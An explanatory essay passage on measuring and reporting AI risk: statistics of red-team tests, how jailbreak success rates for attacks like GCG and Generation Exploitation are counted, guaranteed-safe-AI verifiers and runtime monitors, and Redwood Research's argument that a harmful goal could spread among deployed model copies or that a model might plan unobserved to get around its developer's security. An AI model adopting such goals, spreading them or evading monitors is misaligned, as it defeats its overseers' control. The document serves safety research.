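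The same test gives a very different answer if the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200:

| Rates compared | Result | Probability at higher rate | Probability at lower rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | No failures | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | One failure | 30.9% | 20.1% | 1.54 |
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | No failures | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
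| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | One failure | 2.8% | 19.3% | 0.15 |

The assessor should expect about 5.2 failures in 520 prompts if the failure rate is 1 in 100, and 2.6 if it is 1 in 200. Exactly one failure is fewer than expected at either rate, but it is much less likely at the higher rate, so it lowers the probability of that rate from 50% to 13%. Only four or more failures would favour the higher rate.

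When a test of 520 prompts is used to compare two possible failure rates, one half the other, a single failure favours neither if the higher rate is about 1 in 375. It favours the higher rate if that rate is smaller than this, and the lower rate if it is larger. Kaur describes a clean test as outweighing a single failure when failures are common. That wording is misleading when the higher rate is 1 in 100, because both results then favour the lower rate, and the clean test does so more strongly.

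A single failure can be strong evidence that a model is capable of producing the harmful reply, even if it is weak evidence about how often the model does so. Kaur treats the question of capability separately, comparing a model that has the capability with one that does not. If the test procedure would always find a reproduced failure in a capable model, and would mistakenly report one in an incapable model only 1 time in 20, the finding multiplies the odds of capability by 20.

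A test that finds no failures does not show that none exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution, added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Kaur also shows how an assessor can account for the severity of a failure without exaggerating its probability, by demanding more evidence before release while interpreting each result the same way. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and that the assessor initially considers two failure rates equally likely, one twice the other. A test with no failures must then bring the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower down to 1 in 100 before release is justified. This takes about 914 prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,200 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

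Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The results depend on which two rates the assessor compares, and they apply only to the mix of prompts used in the test.

### What an attack success rate counts

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per test than a fixed list of prompts. In an example by Kaur with invented rates, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence against a model failure rate of 1 in 1,000 relative to 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, a failed campaign is no evidence of which kind is being tested.

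An attack success rate alone therefore does not show how informative a test is. The unit of counting also matters, because an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has completed one campaign rather than 100 independent trials.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how differences in counting can make published rates incomparable. The developers of an attack called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack, GCG. They concluded that their attack was more effective, but the two percentages counted different things:

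- For GCG, a program searched through 500 steps for text to add to a harmful request. The testers then generated one reply and judged whether it was harmful.
- For Generation Exploitation, the testers generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request. Software picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as a success if the judge found that reply harmful.

Even a weak attack can score highly if it is allowed 392 attempts. If each independent reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The 89% is therefore closer to the share of requests that eventually produce a harmful reply than to the share of replies that are harmful.

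Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that single replies succeeded about 20% of the time under most settings. That is below GCG's 31%, but the figures come from separate experiments, so they do not show that GCG is the better attack. A fairer test would give both attacks the same number of attempts.

The more useful rate depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily cares about the chance of at least one success. Someone estimating harm to ordinary users usually needs the chance of a harmful reply to one request. Both estimates also require realistic requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that another collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included questions about how to use adult dating apps, which a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the usage policies.

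Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when both tests use the same prompts and number of attempts. The expected measured rate is

(share of harmful replies detected × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time. If the judge detects 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If, for the second model, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, the measured rate is 60%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet the second model appears considerably less safe. To correct the comparison, testers would have to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

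## Guaranteed safe AI and the reporting of remaining risk

A developer who has estimated how often a model misbehaves still has to tell regulators and the public how much risk remains. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of powerful AI systems to back their risk reports with a proof. They argue that testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of release. They also cite civil engineering, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

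### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* calculates a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A world model lets the specification cover outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide. Without one, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, for example by showing that a collision avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain situation. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier may check each output before it takes effect.

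Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ordinary tests are at levels 1 and 2, and fuzzers are at levels 4 and 5. A level 9 verifier gives a *sound bound*, meaning the true probability of failure in the world model is no higher than the stated number. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

A world model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly one. For the pump controller in the first section, the exact closing time of each valve may be unknown. The model can include every closing time between 1 and 5 seconds, without specifying which are more likely, and the verifier then has to show that the pressure stays safe for all of them. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation* if it includes everything the real system could do.

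If a real valve closes in 0.8 seconds, the guarantee no longer applies. The engineers could widen the range to start at 0.5 seconds, but the controller might then fail the check, or pass only by running the pump too slowly to supply the town. Mobileye's driving rule involves the same trade-off between covering more situations and keeping traffic moving.

### Adding doubt about the model to the bound

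The verifier's bound holds only if the world model and the specification are right. Let b be the proved bound, and d the probability that the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) = (1 − d) × P(harm, if both are right) + d × P(harm, if either is wrong).

The first probability on the right is at most b, and the second is at most 1, so

P(harm) ≤ b + d.

Suppose the verifier proves a bound of 1 in a million, and an assessor estimates a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk is then at most 1.0001%, about 10,000 times the proved bound. Improving the proof to 1 in a billion would make almost no difference. Reducing the chance of a wrong model to 0.1% would lower the limit on total risk about tenfold.

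The limit may be far above the actual risk, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If a wrong model led to harm in 1 case in 1,000, the total risk would be about 1.1 in 100,000. To claim this lower figure, the developer needs evidence of how the system behaves when the model is wrong. The calculation has the same form as the one that uses a program's probability of imperfection.

The bound also needs a unit. If the limit is 1 in a million for each task, and a wrong model is wrong for every task, the chance of any harm in n tasks is at most n × b + d, where b is the proved bound per task and d is the chance that the model is wrong. After 10,000 tasks, the two terms contribute 1% each. After 100,000 tasks, the proved bound contributes 10% and d still contributes 1%, so a better proof would lower the total more than a better model would.

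The risk that the world model is wrong can also build up over time. In an example by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest that operators could run a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

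They also recommend a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model allows and switches control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. If the monitor catches 90% of the model's errors in time for the backup to prevent harm, a 1% chance that the model is wrong adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of harm. The monitor does not help with an error that first becomes visible when the harm occurs, or with a wrong specification, such as one that allows a pressure of 10 bar in a pipe that bursts at 9.

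### The critics and the reply

Two prominent critics of guaranteed safe AI are Andrew Dickson, in an essay, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds developed much of his view while maintaining Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users. He supports formal verification for ordinary software. Nora Ammann, who contributed to the original paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Steve Omohundro, another contributor, added his own answer in the comments.

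| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| A proof covers a simplified model, not the world (Dickson) | The model can be vague if it includes everything that could happen, and monitors can detect errors (Ammann) |
| The model needs very detailed data about starting conditions (Dickson) | Exact predictions need such data, but showing that a temperature stays below a limit often does not (Ammann) |
| Nobody can prove a failure rate of 0% in the physical world (Dickson) | The guarantee can be an upper limit on a probability (Ammann) |
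| Guarantees will cover only short periods (Dickson) | Short periods are enough if a backup can always take over (Ammann) |
| The weights of a large model are too complex to verify (Hatfield-Dodds) | The verifier checks what the model proposes to do, not its weights (Ammann, Omohundro) |
| AI will be able to help write world models only when it is already too dangerous (Dickson) | AI already helps programmers, and could suggest parts of a model for people to check (Ammann) |
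| Nobody can tell whether a machine is the one that the proof describes (Dickson) | Cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link them (Ammann) |
| People can easily turn an AI tool into an agent that acts alone (Hatfield-Dodds) | Infrastructure can refuse any action that comes without a valid proof (Omohundro) |

The replies about zero failure rates and model weights are convincing because the original definition allows probability bounds and does not require anyone to understand the AI system. The reply about short periods is convincing only where a safe backup exists. In the design Ammann describes, an advanced controller may act as long as the verifier can show that, two steps later, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A power grid may have such a backup, but no controller can recall a released pathogen.

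Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander is harder to answer. Its engineers verified properties of the onboard software, but they did not prove that the lander would reach the surface of Mars safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the program. Ammann accepts that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones the proposal is meant for, and that verifying them takes a lot of work, but she expects AI to make the work much faster.

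The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. Omohundro and Max Tegmark have proposed machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take far more biology than anyone knows. Omohundro replies that a safety board could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes only those sequences. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

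Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Omohundro's list also shifts the problem, but experts can examine the list one sequence at a time. With Ammann's test, more of the uncertainty remains in the world model, which has to be right about every relevant interaction between a viral protein and the surface of a cell.

### Whether the doubt can be made small and checked

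The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can make d small for a useful system and show that it is small. In a comment on Ammann's reply, a critic who appears to be Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can build overapproximations that are both sound and informative. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no useful system would pass a check against it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to create a sufficiently accurate model of the world. This is a reason to think such a model can exist, but people might still be unable to check it, since a dangerous system's own model might be as hard to understand as its weights. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. People can then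 challenge the assumptions, but writing them down does not make them more likely to be true.

Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. The critic in the comments complains that supporters use such areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of much more general AI to argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, because a small doubt about a model of a power grid is no guide to how large the doubt would be for an agent that might manipulate its operators.

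The same critic praises monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful because the total risk is b + d, and while the proof limits b, monitoring reduces the harm that can come from d. The name "guaranteed safe" obscures this, and one commenter who works on the approach suggests that it may be a misnomer. The critic also asks for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

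### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest attempt at such a demonstration described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

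The programme has since changed course twice. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less need to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled the work on specialised models and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, wrote in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

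In September 2026, ARIA opened a new call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit threat models and assumptions. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each system they verify. Those attacks should provide some evidence about d, since an attacker who succeeds without breaking the proof must have found an error in the model, the specification or the trusted base.

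Software is the easiest place to test the proposal, because its world model can consist largely of the inputs a program may receive and what an attacker can do. Success there would show that AI makes proofs easier to produce, but would not settle the dispute about physical systems. Ammann plans to extend the work to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. In her thesis, she also recognises that people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI systems write more of the proofs. She treats the link between a proof and a particular machine, which Dickson questioned, as a problem that still needs research.

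### Assumptions without probabilities: seL4

The seL4 project lists the assumptions that its proofs leave unverified. These include correct hardware, assembly code and start-up code, and correct handling of the processor's caches. The proofs also assume that no device, such as a network card, writes directly to memory in a way the kernel does not control. The confidentiality proofs do not cover secrets that leak through timing.

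A reader can infer from this list that the seL4 kernel's C code meets its specification on every input if the assumptions hold. An engineer can also check some of the assumptions for a particular product, for example by finding out which devices can access memory directly. The list doesn't give the probability that an assumption fails, so a reader can't calculate how often a product that uses seL4 will fail.

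When developers change verified code, they have to update the proofs, but this does not check the hardware in any customer's product. Attack tests on real systems provide some evidence about the hardware. Ammann's thesis cites a US defence research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The result supports the proofs' assumptions for those systems but does not give a failure rate.

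### Named probabilities in aviation

Aircraft regulators link words to numbers. US and European guidance for large aircraft classifies each *failure condition* by how serious its effects would be, then limits its average probability per flight hour:

| Failure condition | Required probability | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
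| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

A reader told that a condition is "extremely remote" can estimate how often it would occur across a fleet. If every jet airliner had a condition exactly at the limit for that term, it would occur seven or eight times a year, since jets fly 75 million hours annually. The reader can also compare two aircraft, because the term means the same for both.

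Engineers usually calculate an aircraft system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components and assumptions about how those failures combine, so the reader cannot infer that anyone has observed it. For design errors in software, they rely on guidelines such as DO-178B instead of calculating a rate. After an aircraft enters service, manufacturers and airlines must report certain failures, which can reveal that a calculated rate was too low. Regulators can order repairs or design changes.

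### "Low" and "cannot rule out" in reports on AI models

AI developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards in a *system card*, and some also publish a *risk report* in which they assess how dangerous the model is overall. These documents often include measured rates for particular tests, but their conclusions tend to describe the risk in words such as "low".

"Low" has no fixed value, unlike "extremely remote" in aviation. It could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and it could refer to one reply, one year or the whole time a model is in use. If a developer uses the same scale for both, a reader can infer that it considers a "low" risk smaller than a "moderate" one. "Low" risks from two developers can be reliably compared only if both define the word the same way.

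When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, it means that it lacks the evidence to establish a universal claim, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. The phrase does not indicate how likely the danger is, and would be true whether the probability were 1 in a billion or 90%. It is useful mainly if the developer has committed to stricter safeguards whenever it cannot rule something out, since readers then know what the developer will do.

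Even a detailed argument can leave the failure rate unspecified. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview concludes that planning unobserved to get around the company's security seems beyond the carefulness and strategic skill the model "usually" displays. That would still be true if the model displayed more skill in one session in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 exceptions in a million sessions.

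Checks after release can replace some of these verbal descriptions with numbers. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For rare and severe harms, developers rely more on monitoring and incident reports, which can miss cases.

According to IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026), OpenAI's new guidelines for training advanced models call for audits, the ability to undo changes, and "residual risk completeness". The last term presumably means accounting for every remaining risk, but even a complete list would not show how likely each one is. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This decision suggests that the company judged the risk unacceptable, but does not show how much risk it would have accepted.

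### Alignment assessments made before release

Risk reports often rely on an *alignment assessment*, in which testers look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers do not want. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that these assessments support weaker conclusions than developers assume, because they measure the model's behaviour at the start of deployment. A model that seems well behaved in tests could adopt a harmful goal during an unusual task and pass it on to other copies of itself.

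The copies could influence one another through shared code, memory files or text on the internet. A capable copy might also tamper with the servers that run the others. As a precedent, Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood attributes this to a character trait that spread while the model was in use.

Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that a model adopts a harmful goal in one session in a million. A test of 10,000 sessions would miss this 99% of the time. In a million sessions of real use, the goal would arise once on average if it never spread. But if it spread to a tenth of all sessions whenever it arose at least once, about 63,000 sessions would be affected on average. Even a perfect estimate of the rate before release would then be far below the rate in use.

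Redwood Research considers such spread quite unlikely with current models, and the one precedent does not show how often it happens. It criticizes most developers for not addressing the possibility. It finds no discussion of the problem in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, but says the card gives more evidence on related risks, such as monitoring results, than the system cards for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1.

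Anthropic's Mythos report does discuss the problem, and it partly answers the criticism by arguing that the model has limited strategic skill. Redwood Research largely accepts that argument for now but expects that better models will soon lack this limitation. It also notes that the report's overall risk assessment doesn't mention the problem.

A developer might argue that earlier models showed no such spread, so a slightly better one probably won't either. Redwood Research considers this argument reasonable only if the earlier deployments resemble the new one, and weaker when the new model is more capable. It wants Anthropic to treat spread between copies as a separate risk, and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use instead of applying an estimate for the start of deployment to the whole period.

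### What a usable statement names

seL4's list, aviation's classes and the developers' reports each provide information that the others lack. A statement that readers can use to estimate the remaining risk names six things, shown here for the pump controller with the invented figures from the first section:

1. **The property:** after a valve closes, the pressure never exceeds 10 bar.
2. **The region where it is proved:** closings at a pressure from 2 to 8 bar.
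3. **The share of use outside the region:** 1% of closings, according to the waterworks' records.
4. **The estimated failure rate there, with its interval:** 2%, from 30 failures in 1,500 representative trials, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 2.8%.
5. **The assumptions:** the sensor is accurate to 0.1 bar and the motor responds within half a second. At least one of these fails on about 1 in 1,000 demands, and a tenth of those demands end in failure.
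6. **How operators detect breaches:** a second sensor and a timer on the motor record every disagreement or delay, and the waterworks publishes the counts.

A reader can use these figures to calculate the total failure rate, about 3 in 10,000, and see what would change it. For example, if the published counts show that the sensor fails twice as often as expected, the estimate needs to rise.

Doubt about the specification should appear as a separate number. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that some old pipe cannot withstand 10 bar, adding that 1% to the failure rate would hide that inspecting the pipes could remove the doubt. A language model's general behaviour has no certified region, so the developer would have to leave the second item empty and put 100% in the third.
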